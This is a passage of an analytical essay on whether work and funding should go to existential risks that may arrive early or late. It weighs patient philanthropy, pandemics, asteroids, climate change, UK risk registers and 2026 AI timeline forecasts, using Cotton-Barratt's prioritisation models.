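The difference can be large. Suppose that the early scenario will certainly get 1,000 researcher-years, and that the late one is equally likely to get 1,000 or 19,000. The average late total is 10,000, ten times the early one, so the first model seems to give a ratio of 3.3, as before. But an extra year in the late scenario is worth 1/1,000 in one case and 1/19,000 in the other, which averages about 1/1,900. The formula therefore treats the late scenario as if it will get 1,900 researcher-years. The ratio is now 0.22 × 1.5 × 1.9, or about 0.63, which favors late work.

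Uncertainty about the late total lowers the ratio because most of the value of extra work comes from cases where the field stays small, which an average total doesn't show. Uncertainty about the early total has the opposite effect. If the early scenario were equally likely to get 100 or 1,900 years of work and the late one were sure to get 10,000, the ratio would rise to about 17. Most people would be much more uncertain about the late total than about the early one, so they should expect the first result to be lower than the averages suggest.

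The late scenario also covers five decades, and work accumulates during them. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in each decade, and the totals by then would be 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 researcher-years. The average total is 12,400, but an extra researcher-year is worth what it would be with a total of about 5,200. Just over half of that value comes from the first decade. The early-risk argument therefore gives even someone working on late scenarios a reason to care most about the nearer ones.

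A related mistake is to average the final ratios. Suppose two views are equally plausible. On one, A is worth 10 and B is worth 1, and on the other it's the reverse. The average of A/B is about 5, which seems to favour A, but the average of B/A is also about 5. We should average the values of A and B separately and then divide, which correctly gives 1. Cotton-Barratt makes this point in a footnote, but he asked his colleagues for ratios, and a median of five people's ratios isn't quite the right input for his formula.

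### Work that helps on both dates

In the model so far, each hour of work helps with only one scenario, but real work often helps with both. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives the example of direct research to prepare for AI that comes soon, which also builds a community of researchers who can turn to other problems if AI comes later.

Let an hour of work that helps only if AI comes late be worth 1, and an hour that helps only if AI comes soon be worth 3.3, as in the first model. If work helps in both scenarios, we can add the benefits. An hour on a project aimed at the early scenario that keeps half of its usefulness in the late one is worth 3.3 + 0.5 = 3.8. An hour on a project aimed at the late scenario that would be 70 per cent as useful as specialised work if AI comes soon is worth 1 + 0.7 × 3.3, or about 3.3. This is as much as an hour of specialised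 early work that is useless after the early window closes.

This makes a project's label less important than it first appears. A funder comparing "short-timeline research" with "long-timeline research" needs to ask how much each would achieve in the scenario it isn't aimed at. In many cases the best choice may be work that is fairly useful in both. But some work is of little use outside its intended scenario. Encouraging schoolchildren to consider a career in AI safety does almost nothing for the early scenario, and a safety technique for one existing system may be obsolete by the later one. Such cases are a reason for the separate efforts that Cotton-Barratt suggested.

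Early-focused research that will still be useful decades later counts toward the late total as well as the early one, and a larger late total makes further work on late scenarios less valuable. But this overlap doesn't justify postponing all work on late scenarios. Forethought says that people sometimes need to start now on strategies for long timelines, because delaying them has a downside.

### Investing now and spending later

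Both of Cotton-Barratt's models compare work done now for one scenario with work done now for another. A donor could instead invest the money and pay for work later. This policy, called patient philanthropy, is probably the most serious rival to the early-risk argument, because the first model itself can support it.

Ord guesses that specific research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later, and that invested money might eventually buy twice as much labour. If both guesses are right, a pound saved for the late scenario does at least twenty times as much good there as a pound spent on research now. In the first model, research on the early scenario is only 3.3 times as good as research now on the late one. By that calculation, saving for the late scenario does about six times as much good as working on early AI.

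Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, credits the idea to the economist Philip Trammell, but a contributor to Max_Daniel's thread traces it to the economist Robin Hanson in 2011 and, arguably, to Benjamin Franklin in 1790. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, worked out what happens when patient and impatient funders pay for the same public good. In the simplest cases, the patient funders spend nothing early on and the impatient ones spend nothing later.

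That division of labour is sensible if impatient funders do pay for the early work, but the early-risk argument is about situations where few people do. If AI comes soon and the patient funder's money is still in the stock market, that money will have done nothing to help in the early scenario. Trammell also explained in the forum thread that, for gifts that raise people's consumption, the case for waiting depends on interest rates that partly reflect the recipients' own impatience. A patient donor then earns interest for waiting, which she doesn't mind doing. It isn't clear what the equivalent would be for preventing a catastrophe. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, which defends waiting in general, concedes that there is no simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

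There are also practical replies to the six-to-one calculation. Money saved for an emergency has to be turned into useful work quickly, and experienced researchers are hard to produce at short notice. If AI comes soon, Forethought expects talent to be scarcer than funding, making tens of billions of dollars hard to spend well in the time left. For reducing the risk of an AI takeover, it therefore suggests that researchers and policymakers who can start immediately have most leverage if AI comes soon, while funders probably have more if it takes somewhat longer.

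Money can also be invested in growing a field instead of in the stock market. According to the same note, the effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year, which over twenty years would multiply its resources by between about 7 and 87. The high figure can't be relied on, but spending that helps a field grow might beat the market for a while. This is Cotton-Barratt's second model again, and it can justify spending now without justifying direct research now.

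The debate revived in 2026 with a Forethought podcast episode, *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* In it, MacAskill and Tom Davidson discussed why a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect very high investment returns, plausibly 10 to 100 times the original sum. They also argued that philanthropists don't have to spend everything before human-level AI arrives, and made a case for spending most of the money while AI is rapidly improving itself. If they're right, a saver loses much less when AI comes early than assumed in the argument so far.

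MacAskill suggested in a draft that a large donor might give away 5 per cent of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) thought 30 to 50 per cent was closer to the right amount, partly because philanthropic funding will grow even faster than investments in AI. One reason for that faster growth is that future donors who expect transformative AI already own those investments. In May 2026, a commenter on *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* similarly said that he expects other people's donations to increase and that this significantly influences his own.

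This reply proves less in the first model, where the growth of other people's giving is a reason to favour early scenarios over late ones, but not by itself a reason to spend sooner on a given scenario. For a single problem with a single deadline, the value of an extra unit of work depends on the total done by the deadline, whenever people do it. If other donors are going to make that total enormous, my contribution is worth little whether I give it now or later, and if my money grows tenfold in the meantime, I can still buy ten times as much by waiting. The growth of other people's giving does become a reason to spend sooner if the new money bids up researchers' salaries, if the best opportunities disappear when somebody else funds them, or if work done now makes later work more effective. All of these seem fairly likely.

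*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) is the most detailed attempt to include these effects. It models a single funder who can pay for safety research, pay for influence over AI developers, or invest. Research slowly goes out of date, and influence fades and gets more expensive as competitors arrive. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve. A computer searches for the spending plan that gives the best chance of a good outcome.

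Using their own best guesses, Cook and Corlouer found that funders should spend at least 5 per cent of their capital a year, and up to 35 per cent in some cases. They estimated actual spending at no more than 3 per cent. If the funder's median date for human-level AI was 2030, the best rate for the rest of the decade was between about 25 and 35 per cent, depending on how hard they assumed safety to be. With a median of 2050, it was roughly 5 to 15 per cent. So the funder should spend faster if AI is likely to come soon, but should still spend some of its capital each year if it isn't.

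The choice of spending plan mattered much more in some scenarios than in others. When AI was likely around 2030 and safety was of medium difficulty, the best plan did about 39 per cent better than one that spent a constant 4 per cent a year, half on research and half on influence. When AI was likely around 2050 and safety was hard, it did less than 2 per cent better. In this model, a patient funder who expects AI to come late and safety to be hard would therefore lose little by following the constant plan.

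Cook and Corlouer also describe cases where a funder should prioritize scenarios that differ from her own forecast. Even if her median forecast is 2050, spending quickly for the sake of early scenarios can be worthwhile when research is a poor substitute for influence and influence fades fast or soon becomes expensive. (Cook guessed that influence halves in a little under three years.) Saving for late scenarios while expecting AI soon made sense only occasionally. It required, among other things, a low chance of success now and steep gains that the funder could reach within a few decades. This follows from the S-shaped curve, because a little extra spending does almost nothing on the flat part at the bottom.

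Their figures need at least as much caution as Cotton-Barratt's. The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, and sometimes no longer. He and Corlouer assumed that the available money was growing by 20 per cent a year, based partly on an estimate that the effective altruism community had about $32 billion. More than half of that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt the month after they published. The collapse badly undermined the growth forecast, but it also showed that money a movement plans to spend later can be lost before then.

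A follow-up, Cook's *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (2022), used the model to estimate the value of a better forecast. A funder who was almost certain of medium timelines, then became convinced of short ones and changed her spending to match, did 40 per cent better by the model's measure. One who moved in the other direction did 20 per cent better. This supports Cotton-Barratt's suggestion that better estimates of the inputs could be valuable, though Cook tested only the date of AI, and the first model is at least as sensitive to total work.

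Cook and Corlouer say that the spending model handles research by outsiders poorly, and that this is probably its biggest fault, particularly for people with long timelines. The early-risk argument depends on how much work other people will have done by each date. A funder can therefore use their results to decide how fast to spend under certain guesses, but not to determine how much more valuable work on an early scenario is because the scenario is neglected.

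## Applying the comparison to risks other than AI

At the end of his 2015 report, Cotton-Barratt suggests that people try his models on other existential risks. They would need to know whether a risk's date is uncertain, how much useful work people have already done on it, and how much more they will do before a late date than before an early one. How much the work grows usually matters most, as an example with invented numbers shows.

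### The same dates in a young field and an old one

Suppose that risk A has a 1 per cent chance of arriving in ten years, risk B has a 4 per cent chance of arriving in fifty, and today's work is 1.5 times as relevant to A as to B. The likelihood and relevance terms of Cotton-Barratt's formula multiply to 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, so an extra year of work on A is worth more than one on B only if B will end up with more than about 2.7 times as much total work.

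Suppose both fields are young. A will have received 500 researcher-years by its date, and B will have received 10,000 by its own. B's total is 20 times as large, and work on A is worth 7.5 times as much as work on B. If both fields are mature, the totals might be 50,000 and 100,000. B's total is then only twice as large, and work on A is worth 0.75 times as much as work on B, so work on B is better. The dates, likelihoods and relevance are the same in both cases, so the change in priority comes from how much the work will grow.

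The ratio of past work to current yearly work is a better guide to this growth than a field's age. If the two fields are the same size today and yearly effort stays level, A gets priority only if past work amounts to less than about fourteen years at the present pace. A field with forty years behind it fails this test, with a result of 0.68. But if effort in that field grows by 3 per cent a year, the result is 1.1, so an early date can still justify priority in an old field that keeps expanding.

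However, two risks rarely have fields of the same size. If A's field is the mature one, with 50,000 researcher-years by year ten, and B's is the young one, with 10,000 by year fifty, then work on B is about 13 times as valuable as work on A, although B comes forty years later.

The general version is of limited use to a funder comparing different risks. For a single risk, an early date nearly always means less total work, because whatever people do by 2035 is part of what they will have done by 2075. But when two risks are separate, the one that may come earlier doesn't necessarily get less total work. Someone choosing between pandemics and asteroids therefore has to estimate the total work on each rather than infer it from the dates.

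### Nuclear war and other steady risks

The risk of nuclear war is steady, so it has no particular arrival date. Governments and researchers have been working on deterrence, arms control and crisis communication since the 1940s, so it would be surprising if the total amount of work grew twentyfold in the next few decades.

The field may be younger than it looks, though, because total work includes only work that is still useful. Treaties lapse and experienced negotiators retire. If 45,000 of the researcher-years in the mature-field example had lost their value, the totals would be 5,000 and 55,000, and work on A would be worth about four times as much as work on B. So someone who thinks most Cold War expertise has disappeared has some reason to treat a mature field as a young one.

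Another reason to act early on steady risks, independent of neglect, is that a civilisation-ending catastrophe is more likely to happen in an earlier decade than in a later one. Suppose the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war is 1 per cent a year. The chance that it happens in the first decade is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. It can happen in the fifth decade only if the world first gets through forty years without one, which has a 67 per cent chance, so the chance of a fifth-decade war is 6.4 per cent.

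The first decade is therefore about one and a half times as likely to contain the catastrophe, although the yearly risk never changes. A project that can help in only one of those decades, and would be equally effective in either, is more likely to avert the catastrophe in the first. The size of this advantage depends on the yearly risk. At 0.1 per cent a year, the probabilities for the two decades are nearly equal, at 1.00 and 0.96 per cent.

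The advantage of early work also shrinks because the worlds it saves still face later risks. Suppose a measure halves the yearly risk for ten years and then stops working. If people use it in the first decade, the chance of getting through all fifty years rises from 60.5 to 63.6 per cent. Using it in the fifth decade gives the same result, because the overall chance is the product of the five decades' survival chances, and their order doesn't affect the product. The early measure averts more wars in its own decade, but some of the worlds it saves have a war later. Acting early still secures the years in between and gives people longer to find a permanent solution. For someone who cares only whether civilisation survives to year fifty, that extra time is the only reason to prefer the early measure.

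The case for acting early is stronger for a cut that lasts:

| When people halve the yearly risk for good | Chance of catastrophe within fifty years |
|---|---|
| Never | 39.5% |
| Now | 22.2% |
| After ten years | 26.0% |
| After forty years | 36.4% |

A lasting cut is worth more the sooner people make it, because it covers more years. Waiting ten years costs nearly four percentage points here. (Within the first decade alone the loss is nearly five points, but some of the worlds that an immediate cut saves meet a catastrophe later on.)

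Waiting can still be right if it leads to a better measure. If ten more years of research would let people cut the risk by three quarters instead of half, the fifty-year chance of catastrophe would be 18.2 per cent if they waited, compared with 22.2 per cent if they acted immediately. Ord's advice to leave much direct work until later depends on improvements of this kind.

### Engineered pandemics

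Outside AI, engineered pandemics are probably the best case for the early-risk argument. Nobody knows when one might come, and the yearly chance seems to be rising. In January 2023, peers debated the House of Lords committee report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), which covers how the UK plans for disruptive hazards. The astronomer Lord Rees argued in the debate that the threats from engineered pandemics and massive cyberattacks are surely growing year on year, and he thought planners should look perhaps twenty years ahead (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023).

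A rising risk reverses the result for a steady one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance is 0.2 per cent this year and grows by a twentieth every year. The risk then has about a 2.5 per cent chance of happening in the first decade and about a 13 per cent chance of happening in the fifth. The early case is about a fifth as likely as the late one, so the other terms have to outweigh that difference for it to get priority. If today's work is 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, that case comes out ahead only if the late case will end up with more than 3.4 times as much total work.

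The answer depends largely on whose work we count. Few people specialise in deliberately designed pathogens, and most of them started recently. But public health is an old and very large field, and much of what it produces, such as vaccine factories, disease surveillance and protective equipment, would help whether a virus was designed or natural.

In the young-field example, suppose that general public health adds 5,000 relevant researcher-years by year ten and 10,000 by year fifty. The totals become 5,500 and 20,000, and the advantage of early work falls from 7.5 to about 1.4. A funder who counts only the specialists will overestimate how neglected the early scenario is.

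New money is also reaching the field. Defence Online (2026) reports that the British government has backed a new pandemic strategy with around £1 billion of health protection measures and put £1.83 billion into a network of National Biosecurity Centres. Departments expect to meet their medium-term commitments on biological security by 2028. If this spending is a one-off, it raises the early total by a larger proportion than the late total, which weakens the case for adding more early work. If it is the start of decades of growth, the late total rises too, and the case for early work may get stronger. We can't tell from one government's budget which of these to expect, and advances in AI could change the pace of both attack and defence.

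### Asteroids

An asteroid strike is a steady risk only until astronomers find the asteroid. Once they know its orbit, they can often tell decades ahead whether it will hit Earth. A known collision in 2070 would be like the household's worn brakes, since everyone could plan around the date. The early scenario here is a strike by an asteroid nobody has found yet.

Unlike with AI safety, people also have a fair idea of how hard asteroid defence is. They know how to search the sky for asteroids, and in 2022 NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. In cases like this, Cotton-Barratt advises modelling the difficulty directly instead of using the logarithm.

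Suppose telescopes find a tenth of the missing objects each year. About 35 per cent are still missing after ten years, and about 0.5 per cent after fifty. An extra year's worth of searching would find another 3.5 per cent of the objects in time for a strike in year ten, but only another 0.05 per cent in time for a strike in year fifty. That is almost a seventyfold difference, much more than logarithmic returns would give, even if the search never speeds up. Nearly all the value of extra searching therefore comes from strikes that would happen before the survey was close to finished.

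So an uncertain date can matter a great deal outside AI. But comparing two dates for an asteroid strike doesn't show that asteroids should get priority over pandemics. Strikes large enough to threaten civilisation are extremely rare, and astronomers have already found most of the largest asteroids that come near the Earth.

### Climate change

Climate change is like the leaking pipe in the household example. It does damage now and will do more later, so no single date marks its arrival. UK Climate Risk reports that warming has accelerated since the previous assessment's technical report in 2021. In July 2022, temperatures in the United Kingdom passed 40 °C for the first time, and five periods of heat that summer contributed to almost 3,000 deaths in England.

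Climate change is also one of the largest fields working on a global risk. Work on it will probably grow, but so much is already being done that the late total is unlikely to be many times the early one. An early date therefore adds little to the value of most climate work.

Some parts of climate change have uncertain dates. An ice sheet might begin an irreversible collapse decades sooner than most scientists expect, and few people may be working on how coastal cities would cope if it did. The relevant total for that scenario is the amount of work that would help with a sudden rise in sea level, which could be small even though climate research as a whole is huge.

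The usual reason to cut emissions soon resembles the reason for making a lasting cut in a steady risk, and it doesn't depend on neglect either. Much of the carbon dioxide people emit this year will still be in the air centuries from now. Closing a coal plant ten years sooner keeps ten years of its emissions out of the atmosphere, so there is slightly less warming in every later decade.

### Soon, sudden and sharp

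Ord recommends a different general rule in *The Precipice*, which is to give priority to risks that are soon, sudden and sharp. He has three reasons for including "soon". People can put off dealing with later risks, but not imminent ones. Later risks will probably get more resources, as humanity grows more powerful and more people notice the danger. People can also see more clearly what to do about a risk that is close.

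The point about resources corresponds to Cotton-Barratt's point about total work, and the point about seeing clearly corresponds to the relevance factor. The remaining reason, that people can deal with a later risk later, overlaps with the point about resources, because those people's work increases the total work on that risk. A score based on Ord's rule should therefore not count these two reasons as separate advantages.

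A risk is sudden if it does its damage quickly, leaving little time for an emergency effort, as in a fast AI takeoff. A risk is sharp if smaller disasters of the same kind are unlikely to come first and alarm people. Both properties can keep the total work done on preventing a risk low, whatever its date, so a sudden, sharp risk expected in 2080 might receive less work than a slow one expected in 2040.

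This can change the result for A and B in the young-field example. If a small disaster in year twenty alarmed everyone and raised B's total from 10,000 to 30,000, work on A would be worth 22.5 times as much as work on B. If B gave no warning and its total reached only 1,000, work on A would be worth 0.75 times as much as work on B, and B would deserve priority even though it is forty years further off.

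Nuclear war counts as soon, because it could happen this year, and as sudden. It is less sharp, because people remember Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis. Climate change is neither sudden nor sharp. A pandemic can cross the world in weeks, but Covid-19 was a warning. It's unclear how long the extra attention it brought will last.

The rule has no weights, so it is hard to use when its criteria conflict. One person might put AI first because it is sharp, and another might put nuclear war first because it is soon. The formula can help by making both of them estimate how much useful work each risk will have received by the time it arrives, and how likely it is to arrive at all.

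In *The Precipice*, Ord also proposes dividing the world's resources among risks in proportion to each one's contribution to the total risk, if the risks are equally tractable or nobody knows which are more tractable. Logarithmic returns lead to the same rule. The value of an extra year of work on a risk is then proportional to the risk's likelihood divided by the total work on it, and the best division makes that value equal for every risk.

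A less likely risk can still deserve more money this year if it may come sooner. By the proportional rule, B should receive four times as much total work as A, but it has five times as long to receive it. If neither field has done anything yet and both will work at a steady pace, A should get 1.25 times as much work per year as B, although it is a quarter as likely. Adding the relevance factor would raise A's share further.

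### Official rankings with fixed windows

Governments mostly rank risks by what might happen before a cut-off date. The UK Government published its latest public list, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), in July. According to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years, and of malicious acts such as cyberattacks over two. The UK Health Security Agency also looks five years ahead in its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026).

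Until 2023, officials assessed both malicious and non-malicious risks over two years. In the 2023 debate on extreme risks, a speaker quoted Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, as saying, "If you take a two year outlook, you get the wrong answer." The Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*, which accompanied that year's edition, explains that officials lengthened the window for non-malicious risks because they could assess those risks with confidence over a longer period. They kept the two-year window for malicious risks. The 2026 guide adds that malicious threats can change much more quickly.

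A window gives near risks a higher rank because it leaves out everything that comes after the cut-off. The early-risk argument gives them extra weight because fewer people will have worked on them. The difference shows up in what happens to four invented risks as the window gets longer:

| Risk | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1% chance, in year 10 | 0 | 0 | 1% | 1% |
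| B: 4% chance, in year 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4% |
| Steady risk of 0.5% a year | 1.0% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 22% |
| Rising risk, from 0.2% a year | 0.4% | 1.1% | 2.5% | 34% |

A ranks above B with a ten-year window, which gives B no weight, but B gets four times as much weight as A with a fifty-year window. The longer window moves the rising risk from below the steady one to well above it, which is the problem Lord Rees had in mind. All these changes come from the choice of window and require no assumption about how many people are working on each risk.

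If many researchers suddenly started working on A, the early-risk argument for prioritizing it would immediately become weaker. A's place in a ten-year ranking would change only if their work made the catastrophe less likely or less harmful.

Five years is also too short for the early scenarios that Cotton-Barratt had in mind. A five-year window gives A a score of zero, even though work on A is worth 7.5 times as much as work on B if the fields are young. The British register's shorter, two-year window for malicious acts can also lower the ranking of a near risk. A natural hazard with a 0.5 per cent chance each year has a 2.5 per cent chance over five years, which puts it in the 1 to 5 per cent band of the register's five-step likelihood scale. A deliberate attack with the same yearly chance has a chance of just under 1 per cent over two years, which puts it one band lower.

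Using a window makes practical sense. A hospital deciding how many masks to keep needs to know about the next few years, and forecasts of what a hostile state will do in 2050 aren't very useful. A window resembles the relevance factor in that both reflect how little people can foresee of the far future. But the relevance factor only reduces the value of work on distant risks, while a window excludes those risks from the comparison.

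The register's figures also can't go straight into Cotton-Barratt's formula. The UK Government gives a future pandemic, including one from an unknown pathogen, a 5 to 25 per cent chance over five years, or roughly 1 to 5.6 per cent a year. That estimate is for a pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill. Officials plan for the worst plausible version of each risk and leave out highly unlikely extremes, which would usually include an existential catastrophe.

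The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* shows how much a risk's ranking can change when only the time period changes. The forum asked more than 1,300 experts and leaders to rate how severe each of 33 risks was likely to be over two years and over ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI" ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten. Extreme weather, biodiversity loss and critical change to Earth systems took the top three places over ten years, although environmental risks had fallen in the two-year ranking since the previous survey. Geoeconomic confrontation, meaning the use of trade and finance as weapons, ranked first over two years but wasn't among the top ten risks over ten years.

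The two rankings reflect how bad respondents thought each risk would be. They don't estimate how much good another year of work would do, which is what a funder of early work would want to know. Saadia Zahidi, the World Economic Forum's managing director, also writes in the preface that the forum isn't offering predictions.

The British government deals with slow-moving risks separately. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis* describes 26 long-term risks, including climate change, AI and the spread of engineering biology, and suggests that organisations work through scenarios reaching twenty or more years ahead. It treats the usual probability estimates as less useful for these risks and doesn't place the risks on the register's scale. Pandemics and AI therefore both appear in the government's documents, but a minister can't use the rankings to decide which should get more money.

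## Estimating the inputs for AI in 2026

AI is the only one of these risks for which someone has estimated every term of the formula. But Cotton-Barratt collected those estimates in 2015, and more than half of his "soon" window, which ends in 2035, has passed. Changing only the likelihood ratio, from his median of 0.22 to 1, would raise the first model's result from 3.3 to 15. But we can't change that ratio alone, because whatever convinced forecasters that AI is coming sooner has probably also brought more people into the field.

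### How likely is AI by 2035?

The model uses the chance that AI arrives by the end of 2035, divided by the chance that it arrives in the following five decades. A forecaster whose median date is before the end of 2035 has a ratio above 1, because more than half of the probability is in the first window. With a later median, the ratio could still be above 1, because some of the remaining probability may fall after 2085, which the model leaves out.

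About 1,800 people have answered a question that the user Anthony (2020) posted on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* A single system has to meet several criteria. One, quoted in Manifold's copy of the question, is passing a two-hour Turing test, in which judges question the system and try to tell it from a human. In October 2025 the median answer was June 2033, with a quarter of the probability before October 2028 and a quarter after June 2045. A copy of the page saved by Longterm Wiki in March 2026 showed a median of September 2032, and Metaculus's own list of AGI questions showed October 2032 in July. A straight line between the October 2025 median and upper quartile gives about a 55 per cent chance of such a system by the end of 2035, so the ratio is at least 1.2.

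The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a milestone that should come earlier, which it calls the Automated Coder. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. One of the group's forecasting methods can be done by hand. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member, estimated in August 2026 that AI makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that it will make them about 20 times as fast at the milestone, and that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months. That quantity must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. Starting from a speed-up of only 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, would make the date about two years later. The forecast therefore depends more on whether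 the doubling continues than on how useful the tools are now.

Kokotajlo had already moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group's full model gave 70 per cent by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035. Kokotajlo's colleague Brendan Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 per cent, which still put his ratio at 4 or more. The group's forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so the number should be lower for anyone who expects governments to slow it down.

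The lowest ratio comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute asked its panel when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, meaning a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen, the panel's dates are 2039 for the first quartile, 2050 for the median and 2065 for the third quartile. That works out at about a 14 per cent chance by 2035 and 57 per cent in the following fifty years, a ratio of about 0.25. (This treats the panel's median answers as if one person held them all.)

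The table adds two forecasts from Ord's *Broad Timelines*, one of them his own:

| Forecast | What has to arrive | Chance by end of 2035 | Soon-to-later ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halstead, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | 80% or more | at least 4 |
| Kokotajlo, as Ord reports him | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | about 73% | at least 2.7 |
| Anthony's question on Metaculus | AI that passes a long Turing test and other tests | about 55% | at least 1.2 |
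| Ord | AI that could take over if misaligned, and doubles the rate of progress | about 40% | about 1 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | most of the panel agrees that AI beats strong professionals in every desk job | about 14% | about 0.25 |

Ord's row shows why a median after 2035 isn't enough to bring the ratio below 1. His median is 2038, but the comparison excludes the 10 per cent chance he gives to transformative AI taking more than a century.

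The milestones in the table get harder as the ratios fall, though not in perfect order, so some of the disagreement is about definitions. Cotton-Barratt's milestone was "roughly human-level" general AI, which is closer to the middle rows. But the formula concerns the date by which people need a solution. An Automated Coder could exist before that date. AI could also become dangerous long before it is cheap enough, and good enough at every desk job, to satisfy most of a panel. If so, 0.25 is too low even for someone who trusts the panel completely.

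There is also some reason not to trust it completely. In the same survey, the experts' median forecast for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR, which measures this, had already added a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. That is a reason to move up from 0.25, but it doesn't test anyone's forecast for 2050. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that every group of forecasters had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable.

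The two-decade window could also start in 2026, which would put the cut-off at 2046. The Metaculus ratio would then be at least 3 and the panel's about 0.7. But if the cut-off belongs where the best strategies diverge, as Cotton-Barratt thought, it is probably nearer 2030 than 2046 for somebody deciding in 2026 whether to retrain.

### How much work will there be?

EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* reports a count of about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025 at organisations that describe their work as AI safety, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy and related subjects. An earlier count by the same researcher found about 400 in 2022. Only five of the 70 technical groups on the 2025 list existed in 2015, and they had fewer than 60 people in total at the sizes the list gives. Extrapolating back from 2025 at the fitted growth rate for technical staff, 21 per cent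 a year, gives about 90 technical staff in 2015.

These numbers may be too low or too high. A researcher at a listed Berkeley centre thought his group had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that the count missed many academics and Chinese groups. Someone at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 people thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant. 80,000 Hours estimated that several thousand people were working on major AI risks, counting those at AI companies and universities.

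Money is harder to compare. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis* puts philanthropic funding for AI safety at $110 to $130 million in 2024. Cook and Corlouer roughly estimate that effective altruism funding grew by 37 per cent a year from 2015 to 2021, or between six and seven times in all, but their figure covers everything the movement funds, including malaria nets.

To get from headcounts to total work, suppose that the whole field has always grown by 25 per cent a year, which is about its recent average. People had then done around 600 researcher-years by the end of 2015 and 5,500 by the end of 2025. The totals at later dates depend on how long the growth lasts:

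| After 2025, the field | Total by 2030 | Total by 2035 | Total by 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays at 1,100 people | 11,000 | 16,500 | 44,000 |
| grows 25% a year until 2030, then stays level | 17,000 | 34,000 | 117,000 |
| grows 25% a year until 2035, then stays level | 17,000 | 51,000 | 307,000 |

If AI arrives in 2030, the 2060 total is 4, 7 or 18 times as large as the early total. If it arrives in 2035, the 2060 total is only about 3 to 6 times as large. The tenfold gap of 2015 is still possible, but it requires both very early AI and a field that keeps growing quickly into the 2030s. For the full window up to 2035, a ratio nearer 4 or 5 is probably better.

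The undercounting hardly affects this, because if the true workforce has always been three times the count, all the totals triple and the ratios stay the same. An emergency effort would matter much more. If alarm about AI in 2030 doubled the work done by then, without changing the late total, every gap for that date would halve.

### The other two inputs

The 2015 poll on relevance gave today's work an advantage of 1.5 in the early case, and nobody seems to have repeated it. That looks low for AI built in the next two or three years, because we know which companies are likely to build it, roughly how they will do it, and who will be in government. Much of this will have changed by 2035. Ord points out that there were no large language models nine years before he wrote, and that the leading companies may be different by 2035, perhaps because an investment bubble has burst. The advantage is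 therefore concentrated in the first few years of the window. An estimate of 3, the highest in the 2015 poll, seems reasonable for 2028, and 1.5 may be too high for 2035.

People have probably now done more work for early AI than for late AI. In 2015 the median researcher thought they had done three times as much for late AI. Since then, much of the technical field has moved to working on systems that already exist, by studying language models and developing ways of looking inside them.

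### Likelier but less neglected

Many people expect AGI to arrive early, so it is no longer eccentric to prepare for that. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports that Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years.

In the first model, the case for working on early AI has strengthened overall since 2015. With the Metaculus ratio of 1.2, a relevance advantage of 1.5 and a fourfold gap in total work, an extra hour is worth about 7 times as much on early AI as on late AI. With the panel's ratio of 0.25, it is worth 1.5 times as much. But the early-risk argument now contributes less to the result, because relevance and neglect together multiply the weight of the early case by 6, down from 15 in 2015. If the gap in total work closed, an extra hour would still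 be worth 1.8 times as much on early AI under the Metaculus forecast, but this would rest almost entirely on the ordinary reason for preparing for what is likely, with a small contribution from foresight.

The second model, in which work attracts more work, shows the loss better. Suppose people have now done twice as much work to prepare for early AI as for late AI. The Metaculus ratio then gives 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, nearly the same as the 0.66 of 2015. Early AI has become more than five times as likely relative to late AI, but it is no longer neglected, which cancels the whole gain.

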